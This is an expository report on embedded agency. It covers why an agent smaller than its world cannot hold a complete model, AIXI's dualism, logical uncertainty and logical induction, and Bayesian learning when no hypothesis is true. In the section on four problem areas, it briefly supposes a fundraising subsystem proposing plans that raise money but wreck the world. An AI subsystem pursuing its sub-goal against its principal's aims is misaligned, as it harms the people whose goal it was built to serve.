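# Goal-directed agents whose world-models are smaller than the world

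## What is an embedded agent, and what is its world-model for?

An embedded agent is an agent that is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People, animals, robots, and programs running on physical computers are all embedded agents. The term distinguishes them from the dualistic agents that the standard theory of rational choice mostly describes. A dualistic agent stands outside its environment, exchanges only actions and observations with it, and can represent every way that environment might be. An embedded agent is too small to hold a complete model of the world that contains it, so it has to plan with a partial one, and how well its plans work depends a good deal on what that model leaves out.

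Most people now know the problem in the form that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gave it. This survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the theory of AI. The survey's argument is easier to follow after seeing the ordinary picture of a goal-directed agent.

### Predict, score, choose

A goal-directed agent chooses its actions for their expected results. To do that it needs a world-model, which is whatever it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. The agent predicts the result of each action available to it, scores each result, and takes the action with the best score.

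A delivery robot works in a building with 100 doors. On any given day, each door is passable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Two routes lead to the robot's destination. Each goes through five doors, and the routes have no doors in common. The robot's program and its map of the two routes are fixed, and it has four bits of memory for recording the condition of the doors. A delivery scores 1 if the robot arrives and 0 if it meets a blocked door on the route it chose.

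With nothing recorded, the robot predicts that each route will be clear with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so it has no reason to prefer either. Once it learns that a door on the first route is blocked, its prediction for that route drops to 0 and it takes the second. If it knew the condition of every door, it would fail only on days when both routes are blocked. That happens with probability (1 − 0.59)², or about 0.17, so it would deliver 83% of the time. The value of a perfect world-model to this robot, given this goal, is the increase from 59% to 83%. A model that never changed its choice of route would have no value to it, however accurate.

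The example already contains most of the standard vocabulary, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out at textbook length. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment: here, where the robot is and which doors are passable. An action is one of the things the agent can do in a state, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that learn from trial and error, utility arrives in instalments called rewards. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

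$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A Markov decision process puts the pieces together. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever path led there.

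A Markov decision process assumes that the agent sees the state, but the robot can't see most of the doors. The textbook remedy is for the agent to keep a probability for each state the world might be in, given everything it has observed, and to plan with those probabilities. This loses nothing in principle, but Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable" for all but small problems.

An agent's prior is the probability it gives to something before a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards, by Bayes' rule. The robot has a prior of 0.1 that a particular door on the first route is blocked. If it then hears that the route is blocked somewhere, its posterior for that door is 0.1/0.41, or about 0.24.

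A bit is an amount of memory with two possible settings, so four bits have 16 possible settings. A bit is also the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits by the formula $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Roughly, it is the average number of bits per outcome that an ideal code needs to record a long run of outcomes. The entropy of one door is 0.47 bits, less than a full bit because the door is much more likely to be passable than not. The entropy of the whole building is 46.9 bits.

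### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain embeddedness through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can also hold the entire game in his head. The only thing he might not know is which game he is playing, so he holds every possible game in his head and knows exactly what any sequence of button presses would produce in each. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach his brain. He can regard himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom".

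Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. Her actions are part of that world, so she has no separate function that she can feed different actions into. She is also smaller than the world and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. The usual account of learning therefore doesn't fit her, because it requires an agent to start with a large collection of fully detailed candidate worlds and rule out those that the evidence contradicts. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can study and alter herself, but she has no guarantee that the changes will be improvements.

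### AIXI, or Alexei in one line

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 under the name AIXI, as a definition of an ideally intelligent agent, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in a single line. Let $x_t$ stand for the observation and the reward $r_t$ that reach the agent at step $t$, and let $1{:}m$ mean every step from 1 to $m$. The line then comes to this:

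$$a_k = \underset{a_k}{\arg\max} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents a guess about the environment. Given the agent's actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it prints observations and rewards, $x_1$ to $x_m$. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, so the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit, and a 10-bit program starts with four times the weight of a 12-bit one. These weights are AIXI's prior, which gives more weight to simpler worlds.

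The condition under the last sum admits only programs whose output matches the observations and rewards, including those already received. AIXI therefore learns by eliminating programs whose output differs from what it receives, while the remaining programs keep their relative weights. (The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change which action scores highest.) The remaining weighted programs are AIXI's posterior, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this mixture its "world model".

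The rest of the line describes the planning. The present step is $k$ and the agent's last step is $m$, so the bracket contains all the reward still to come. Each sum with an $x$ under it averages over what the agent might observe and receive next. Each max picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. The sums and maxes alternate in order of time because later choices can depend on earlier observations, and the arg max at the front returns the action to take now. This is the same procedure the robot used, but it takes every computable environment into account.

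AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though Genewein and colleagues note that others can beat it in individual environments. AIXI can also perform badly because of its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) recounts the example of a "dogmatic" prior, which puts nearly all its weight on worlds where the agent is punished forever if it departs from some fixed policy. As long as that policy earns a tolerable reward, AIXI sticks to it and never finds out that the punishment doesn't exist.

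AIXI is dualistic because its formula feeds actions into each program $q$ from outside, as input. No program computes the actions, and nothing that happens inside a program can interfere with the arg max that selects them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and also compare it to a person playing a video game, so Hutter, who invented AIXI, agrees with its critics on this point. In 2012 Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and a reward that depended partly on its battery level. Such a robot could learn that a flat battery means low reward, but its model cannot represent the fact that the battery also powers the computation that picks its next action.

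The dualistic picture works well enough where the world really resembles a video game. Hutter reports that a scaled-down, computable approximation of AIXI learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

AIXI is also larger than any environment it considers. A computer could run every $q$, but it could not run AIXI, whose choice depends on a sum over all programs, including those that run forever without producing the required output. Hutter says that with a fixed finite lifetime, AIXI's actions are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but can never confirm that the guesses have settled. AIXI is therefore not among its own hypotheses, and neither is any world that contains an AIXI. If two such agents met, each would face an environment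 outside its hypotheses, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that the theorems guaranteeing accurate predictions would no longer apply.

Their own remedy is an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself, and which predicts its own actions along with everything else. This agent is still an idealisation with unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter name the same lack of computational limits as the main limitation of an earlier repair of AIXI. Progress on including an agent in its own model has done little to solve Emmy's separate problem of fitting a model inside a small agent.

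MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a companion text to the survey, objects that AIXI defines rationality only by constructing an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. *Embedded World-Models* accepts that all theory idealises, and that a theory can explain something about real agents without being practical to run. But the objection still seems right, because a theory of agents smaller than their world has to explain how such agents work, and AIXI's idealisation removes the size limit. AIXI is still useful as the clearest statement of what an agent would do with unlimited space.

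### Four features and four problem areas

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which agents like Emmy differ from agents like Alexei. Embedded agents

- have no well-defined input and output channels;
- are smaller than their environment;
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- consist of parts similar to those of their environment.

The features overlap. An agent can improve itself because it is made of parts it can change. An environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's own output ends.

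These features create four problem areas. Decision theory for an embedded agent has to explain what choosing the best action means when the choice is itself a fact about the world. Suppose an agent cares only about money and knows that it will take a ten-dollar bill rather than a five. It then gives probability 0 to taking the five, so the usual calculation of what would happen if it took the five divides zero by zero. Embedded world-models is the problem of making good models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Robust delegation is the problem of ensuring that when an agent builds or becomes a more intelligent successor, the successor keeps serving the original goal. Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside a single agent. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might create a subsystem to raise money for this, and the subsystem might propose plans that raise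 the money but wreck the world.

The rest of this report is about embedded world-models. This area includes the loss of realizability (the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses), logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes), and how models at different levels of detail fit together. It also includes ontological crises, which occur when an agent's goal is stated in terms that its improved world-model no longer contains.

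Of Emmy's four features, the delivery robot has only one to any serious degree: it is smaller than its environment. Its sensors and wheels are clear channels, it never rewrites its own program, and the building contains no copies of it. It is therefore useless for the puzzle about the two banknotes, but it suits questions about world-models because any delivery it loses beyond the unavoidable 17% is due to something it failed to learn or retain about the doors. The doors hold 46.9 bits of uncertainty, and the robot has four bits to use on them. To use those bits well, it will need three operations: attention, coarse description and category matching.

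## Why can an agent not hold a complete model of the world it is part of?

Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". This answer mixes at least four arguments: that recording the world takes too much space, that representing uncertainty about it takes even more, that a model of everything would have to include itself, and that an agent that knows how the world works can still lack the time to calculate what will happen. The arguments have different premises, and one fails in its usual form.

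### Recording the doors

Each of the building's 100 doors is either passable or blocked, so a plain record takes 100 bits. An ideal code, which gives the shortest descriptions to the most common combinations of door states, reduces the average to the building's entropy of 46.9 bits. No code can do better, and the robot has only four bits.

To hold an exact record as often as possible, the robot could use 15 of its 16 memory settings for the 15 most likely combinations (every door passable, then 14 with a single door blocked) and the last for "something else". It would then have a complete record of the doors on about one day in 14,700, or once every 40 years.

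Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, makes the same point about physical agents in general. Their memory, computing speed and channels for receiving information are all finite, so they can't keep a separate internal state for every state of the world. If the world has more possible states than the agent, some of the agent's states must stand for several of the world's. But this proves only that there are some possible states the agent couldn't record exactly. A small memory could still hold the actual state if that state has a short description. This is rare with independent doors, but might be possible in a world with more pattern.

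### Listing the possibilities

An agent that doesn't know the state of the world has to represent its uncertainty. The most direct Bayesian method is to list every possible state and give each one a weight. For the doors this takes 2¹⁰⁰ weights, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer reading a billion weights a second would take about 40 trillion years to read them all.

This argument is weaker than the number makes it seem, because the robot's prior also fits on one line: every door is passable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The difficulty begins when the robot receives evidence. Suppose it learns that the first route, which has five doors, is blocked somewhere. The probability that each of those doors is blocked rises from 0.1 to 0.24, and the five doors are no longer independent. If the robot then finds one of them passable, the probability for each of the other four rises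 to 0.29. A list of 100 separate probabilities can't represent this dependence.

The robot could keep its one-line prior, store the report next to it, and calculate probabilities as it needs them. This saves space but takes more calculation, and with many overlapping reports the amount can become enormous. So the argument rules out the written-out table but not a compact prior, though an agent with a compact prior still has to work out what that prior implies.

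### Modelling the modeller

So far the robot has only tried to model the doors, but its own memory is in the building too. If the memory has $m$ bits, a complete record of the building has to cover $100 + m$ bits. Extra memory doesn't help, because every bit added is one more bit to record, so the robot is always 100 bits short. There also seems to be a regress, because a model of everything includes the agent, which includes the model, which includes the agent again.

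*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) gives a physical version of this argument, in which a system's model of itself can draw only on the information that the system preserves. Different microscopic states can leave the same information behind, and the system can't tell such states apart. If they then develop differently, it can't predict from its self-model which future it will have. This seems right, but it is essentially the storage argument applied to the system itself, because there are more microscopic states than records to tell them apart.

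The regress is a weaker argument, because a text can contain a complete description of itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. The trick also works in English:

> Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out all of it, including the quotation. This doesn't require infinite nesting, because the writer uses the quoted words twice, once as the text to copy and once as the text to put in quotation marks. An agent's world-model could refer to the agent's own program in the same way.

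A whole does not always need a longer description than its parts. A few words are enough to specify the list of all 100-digit numbers, while a typical number on that list takes about 100 digits. If doors 51 to 100 in a building always matched doors 1 to 50, a record of the first 50 doors and that rule would describe all 100. An agent can also represent itself with any program that behaves as it does, and that program may be much shorter than the one it runs on. So the fact that an agent is part of the world does not by itself imply that it can't contain an exact description of the world.

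Wolpert (2024) takes this objection furthest. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* proves that, under two assumptions, a computer can simulate the whole universe it is part of, including itself. The assumptions are that a computer program could calculate everything measurable in the universe, and that the universe can contain a general-purpose computer. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which, roughly speaking, guarantees that programs can make use of their own full text. The simulation contains a computer that runs the same simulation, and so on, without contradiction.

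Two details of the proof matter a great deal for a small agent. The computer's memory must be extendable by any finite amount, any number of times. The simulation also lags behind the universe, so, as Wolpert notes, anyone watching it would see a delayed copy of their own universe. An agent could therefore have an exact model of its world and still get every forecast after the event.

Demski and Garrabrant accept much of the quine objection. They allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, but be able to infer the consequences only very approximately. The computation argument rests on this limit on inference, and the quine objection does not refute it.

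### Knowing the rules but not the results

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through. Chaos theory had already shown that a forecaster may need the complete starting conditions as well as the laws. Even with both, a forecaster of an irreducible system must still carry out nearly as many steps as the system does. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* contrasts an idealised planet with a simple system called Rule 30. A formula gives the planet's position after a million orbits directly, but the only way to find Rule 30's millionth step seems to be to run through all the steps before it.

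Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule, and it works just as well with doors. Suppose the doors of a second building stand in a ring. A door is blocked tomorrow if exactly one of these statements is true today:

- its left-hand neighbour is blocked;
- the door itself or its right-hand neighbour is blocked, or both are.

On day 0 only door 50 is blocked. There are 256 rules of this type, so eight bits pick out the rule, and seven more pick out the starting door. Those 15 bits determine which doors are blocked on every day. But the obvious way to find out whether door 17 is blocked on day 1,000 is to work through all 1,000 nights, which takes about 100 bits of working memory to hold each day's doors. The robot could have all 15 bits in its fixed program and still be unable to use them, because it has only four bits of working memory.

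A faster computer would finish sooner, but it would still need the same number of steps, as MathWorld points out. Some systems do allow shortcuts, including, according to Wolfram, all those with plainly repetitive or nested behaviour.

To argue that a system has no shortcut, Wolfram relies mainly on examples whose patterns look so complicated that a significant shortcut seems implausible. The simplest definition of irreducibility excludes some systems that ought to count. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes one whose future can be reached only through steps very similar, but not identical, to its own. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, offer a definition that allows for such systems, and prove that no calculation of an irreducible system's $n$th state can be faster than simulating the system. This shows that the idea is coherent, but someone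 still has to show that each particular system meets the definition.

An embedded agent has a harder task than an outside forecaster, because its computer is part of the system it wants to predict and performs only some of that system's steps. If the world as a whole is computationally irreducible, the agent can't predict all of it before it happens. It can still predict some parts, such as a planet's orbit, and some rough features of the rest.

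The claim that an agent is smaller than its world should therefore be about capacity. The agent has fewer possible states than the world and computes fewer steps than the world goes through. Length of description is the wrong measure, since 15 bits can describe a building for ever. An agent with limited capacity may be able to store a perfect description of its world, but it can't expand it in full detail, or can't do so in time, so it can answer only some of its questions before it has to act. A small agent in a complicated world can't have a model that is complete for planning, because such a model would answer all of those questions in time.

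### Why a Bayesian knows every theorem

In the building with the ring of doors, the robot has logical uncertainty about door 17. It knows the rule and the starting position, so it needs no further observation, but it hasn't done the calculation.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that separates ordinary uncertainty from uncertainty that thought alone could resolve. Someone knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, and no amount of thought will tell them how the coin landed. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which they could work out without any new information. For decades, mathematicians had this second kind of uncertainty about Fermat's last theorem. They accepted axioms that imply the theorem, but didn't know whether it was true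 until it was proved in 1994.

Giving the digit a probability seems the natural thing to do, but standard probability theory doesn't allow it. The theory spreads probability over possible worlds, all of them logically consistent. If A implies B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so

$$\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B).$$

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Then every statement logically implies that this digit is 7, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated π. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

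Logicians who study knowledge have the same problem and call it logical omniscience. In their usual models, an agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, so it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem in 1962, and treats it as a question of how far to idealise the agent. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four remedies: list the agent's knowledge sentence by sentence, restrict it to matters the agent is aware of, restrict it to what the agent's own algorithm can work out, or let the agent consider logically impossible worlds. They think the best choice depends on the application. A planner, however, also needs to know how likely a statement is to be true when it hasn't yet worked out whether it is.

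Logical uncertainty also affects learning from observation. Suppose the robot is unsure which of two rules governs the ring of doors, and on day 1,000 it finds door 17 blocked. Bayesian updating shifts probability towards the rule that predicted this. But the robot doesn't know what either rule predicted until it has worked through 1,000 nights under that rule. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, an agent can't tell how much credit to give a belief for its predictions if it doesn't know the belief's consequences.

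### Why more computing time isn't enough

No program can achieve omniscience, however long it runs, at least for any consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that such a theory leaves some sentences undecided, and that no program can extend it into a consistent theory that decides every sentence.

No program can calculate a probability for every sentence while obeying the laws of probability and giving 1 to everything the theory proves. Suppose one could. A second program could then go through the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation. Given the sentences accepted so far, at least one of the two has a probability of at least one half. The second program would calculate both probabilities more and more exactly until one was definitely above one third, and accept that option.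 The accepted sentences would always have a positive probability of being true together, so they would never contradict each other or the theory. The program would eventually decide every sentence this way, which Gödel's theorem shows no program can do.

This leaves a choice, according to Demski and Garrabrant, between probabilities that no computer can calculate and probabilities that are inconsistent with the theory. A real agent has to use the inconsistent ones. Demski and Garrabrant report that an agent does badly if it starts with computable probabilities and updates them on each new theorem once it is proved. None of the hypotheses behind those probabilities is correct, and the agent's beliefs swing back and forth without settling on reasonable values.

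### Logical induction

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by the agent's own probabilities, that together are certain to lose it money. The classic argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them is open to a Dutch book. This standard is too strict for an agent with limited time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookie can make a Dutch book against an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent lacks. If the agent will buy or sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar when the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a bookie who has calculated the digit is certain to profit. A bookie who secretly knew the result of a coin toss could also profit, but that wouldn't be a Dutch book, because the coin toss, unlike the digit, could have come out differently.

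Logical induction weakens the standard by counting only bets that a computer can find quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. On each day $n$, the agent sets a price for every sentence, and a share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences, $D_n$. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the market's prices. Only efficient traders count, meaning a computer can produce their orders for day $n$ in time bounded by some fixed power of $n$.

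To see whether a trader beats the market, consider all the values its holdings might have:

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Big\}$$

Here $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ is what the trader buys and sells on day $i$ at the market's prices, including the cash it spends or receives. Each $\mathbb{W}$ labels sentences true or false in a way that is consistent, under the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with the proofs found by day $n$. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound, so its possible gains are unlimited while its risk is limited. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

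If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. The trader would risk 50 cents a day until the sentence was proved, and make a certain 50 cents a day after that. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that at least one of two sentences holds, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each would cost five dollars in total and be worth at least ten dollars.

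Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any such theorem prover there is a program whose prices meet this criterion. Each day the program combines the orders of a growing collection of traders and searches for prices at which the combined orders gain almost nothing. This works only if traders adjust their orders continuously as prices change. Otherwise a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" would have no stable price. This is an example of the wider difficulty of describing something that responds to the description.

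The criterion guarantees that every price settles down, and that in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0. Getting theorems to 1 and contradictions to 0 is easy by itself, since a program could simply give every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 from then on. The more impressive guarantee concerns sentences that nobody has had time to prove. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be a series of theorems that a computer can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Then

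$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1.$$

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program until it finishes proves the claim for any one input, though each run may take far longer than the one before. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor is nearly certain of the claim about input $n$ by day $n$, long before the run would finish. Otherwise, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying these claims at low prices and waiting for the proofs. When a series has no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the inductor learns how often each outcome occurs. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

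So an agent can have sensible beliefs about calculations it hasn't done, and this seems the best available replacement for omniscience. It is a theoretical answer, and its limits are severe. The guarantees hold only eventually, and no program can calculate how long that takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence, the days by which its price must pass 90 cents, 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on if the sentence is a theorem. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below a dollar, so it would miss one of these deadlines. The program could then separate provable sentences from unprovable ones, which is impossible.

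The method also assumes computing power that grows from day to day, but the robot is fixed at four bits. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". They also leave open how to reason about impossible suppositions. In 1993 mathematicians could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem was proved, supposing it false implied every statement, because any statement follows from a contradiction. This problem matters to any agent that can predict its own choice but still has to compare it with the alternatives.

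The most serious gap for a planner is that nothing directs a logical inductor towards the questions that matter to a decision. It assigns probabilities to every sentence in its language, and there is no obvious way to make it concentrate on door 17. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that an agent with limited resources could consult a partly trained inductor about which facts are likely to be relevant to its question, and sometimes spend time training it further, but they describe this as purely speculative.

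## What does Bayesian learning lose when no hypothesis is true?

Most theorems about how well Bayesian learning works assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Alexei meets this condition because his hypotheses include every possible game. Emmy doesn't meet it, because any hypothesis small enough for her to store and use will be wrong about something.

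When realizability holds, the agent's probabilities for everything it will observe, however far ahead, converge with probability 1 to those it would have if it knew the true environment. This follows from a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962, which Meulemans and colleagues build on. The environment can keep changing, and can even contain other agents that learn, as long as the agent initially gave nonzero probability to the hypothesis that describes it. Without realizability, the theorem no longer applies, but a weaker guarantee still holds.

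### The guarantee that survives

Log-loss is a common way to score probabilistic forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what happened loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 0 bits if $p$ was 1, one bit if $p$ was 1/2, and two bits if $p$ was 1/4. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so the losses add. The total loss over a series of observations $x$ is therefore $-\log_2$ of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole series.

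Let $w(h)$ be the prior of hypothesis $h$, and $h(x)$ the probability of the series if $h$ is true. The Bayesian agent mixes its hypotheses, so it gives the series the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_h w(h)\,h(x).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and $\xi(x) \ge w(h)\,h(x)$. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w(h)}.$$

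The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most $-\log_2$ of that hypothesis's prior. For a prior of 1/1000, this is about 10 bits, however many predictions the agent makes. Over 10,000 predictions, that averages at most about a thousandth of a bit each. The derivation assumes nothing about the true environment, so the guarantee holds whatever the world is like.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of their probabilities as the agent's trust in them. Whenever an expert predicts better than the agent, the agent trusts it more, and the agent would copy the expert exactly before losing more than the 10 bits. They argue that, for the same reason, AIXI, the ideal agent whose hypotheses are all possible programs, predicts almost as well as the best computable predictor in any world. Its computability assumption is therefore about its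 competitors, not about the world, as is often said.

The guarantee compares the agent only with its own hypotheses. If they all predict badly, the agent may too.

### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches flips of a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 and that it is 3/4. It starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Heads is three times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After h heads and t tails, the odds are 3^(h − t).

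A fair coin can easily land heads 55 times in 100. The agent's odds are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis. In about three out of four runs of 100 flips, the agent finishes with odds of at least 81 to 1 for one of its two hypotheses.

More evidence doesn't make the agent settle on one hypothesis. Each flip raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds by the same amount with equal probability, so the logarithm follows a random walk, which passes every level infinitely often. At some point the agent will give odds of a million to one in favor of 3/4, later a million to one in favor of 1/4, and so on without end. Its confidence also tends to grow. After 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is ordinary, and it produces odds of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1.

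The loss guarantee still holds. With 55 heads in 100 flips, the total loss is 112.8 bits for the 3/4 hypothesis and 113.8 bits for the agent. The difference of one bit is the most that a prior of 1/2 allows. A forecaster who gave heads a probability of 1/2 on every flip would have lost 100 bits.

The endless oscillation depends on an exact tie between the two hypotheses. If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.51, the odds would drift upwards and the agent would eventually settle on 3/4. In simple settings, a Bayesian without a true hypothesis settles on the one with the lowest average log-loss, provided there is no tie for lowest. This is hardly an improvement here, because the agent becomes permanently certain of something false.

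The agent has enough data to discover its mistake. If the probability of heads really were 3/4, its average loss would be 0.81 bits per flip, but it is about 1.21. Updating by Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. An agent that also compared its average loss with the loss its favourite hypothesis implied would find out that it needed a new hypothesis, though not which one.

### Other failures, and what they do to plans

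Demski and Garrabrant's list of what can go wrong without realizability starts with an unstable posterior and also includes poor calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 75% probability happen 75% of the time. When the coin-watcher trusts its 3/4 hypothesis, it gives heads a 75% probability, but heads comes up half the time.

Estimates of averages can be wrong by any amount, even when the predictions are nearly perfect. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion dollars, but under an agent's best hypothesis the chance is one in a trillion. The difference will almost never noticeably affect the agent's log-loss, but the agent will estimate the average loss at one dollar when it is actually a thousand.

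The agent can also be wrong about hidden quantities and about causes. Suppose two doors are always locked on the same days because a caretaker locks both. A robot whose hypotheses leave out the caretaker might conclude that the first door's lock controls the second's. It could predict both doors perfectly for years, but if it forces the first lock in order to open the second door, the second door will stay locked.

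This last kind of failure seems the most serious for a planner. Log-loss measures how well the agent predicts what it actually observes, but a plan depends on what would happen if the agent took actions it may never have tried.

Even when an agent has nothing left to try, a small loss in prediction can come with a large loss of utility. Suppose the coin-watcher can bet a dollar on either side of the coin, winning 50 cents if it is right and losing the dollar if it is wrong. Once it is convinced that one side has a probability of 3/4, it expects to gain 12.5 cents per flip. It actually loses an average of 25 cents, and it keeps betting on almost every flip.

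The known results about AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability. One is that AIXI is optimal on average over its own prior, which Demski and Garrabrant call fairly trivial because it is essentially AIXI's definition. The other is about a modified AIXI that uses Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the current probabilities, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and after a while picks again. This agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best achievable in any environment that a program with access to coin tosses could generate.

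The random picks are meant to make the agent explore. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that an ordinary Bayesian agent may never learn to act well even when one of its hypotheses is true. For example, AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tries the actions that would correct its beliefs. Realizability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the known guarantees about actions.

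### When the map changes the road

In the examples so far, realizability failed because the agent had too few hypotheses. It can also fail because the world responds to the agent's model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road still under construction. The construction team will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be right, however detailed.

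Rock-paper-scissors leads to the same problem if both players want to win and can predict each other better than chance. If Ann foresees that Bob will play rock, she plays paper. But if Bob foresees this, he plays scissors, and Ann's prediction was wrong. Assuming realizability in games may therefore lead to a contradiction, whereas in other settings the assumption is usually consistent, even if unrealistic.

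Game theorists usually resolve this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to play each move with probability 1/3. This removes the contradiction, but only by assuming that the players have correct beliefs about each other from the start, without explaining how they could learn those beliefs.

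In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game endlessly, each choosing the best response to its own beliefs, end up playing something close to a Nash equilibrium. The main condition, which they called a grain of truth, is that each player gives some probability to the others' actual strategies. This amounts to realizability in games. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose priors are spread over that class.

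Leike and colleagues give a small class of strategies that works. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but switches permanently to defection if the opponent defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems too likely to defect soon, and then to defect. This best response is also in the class, so both players have their grain of truth.

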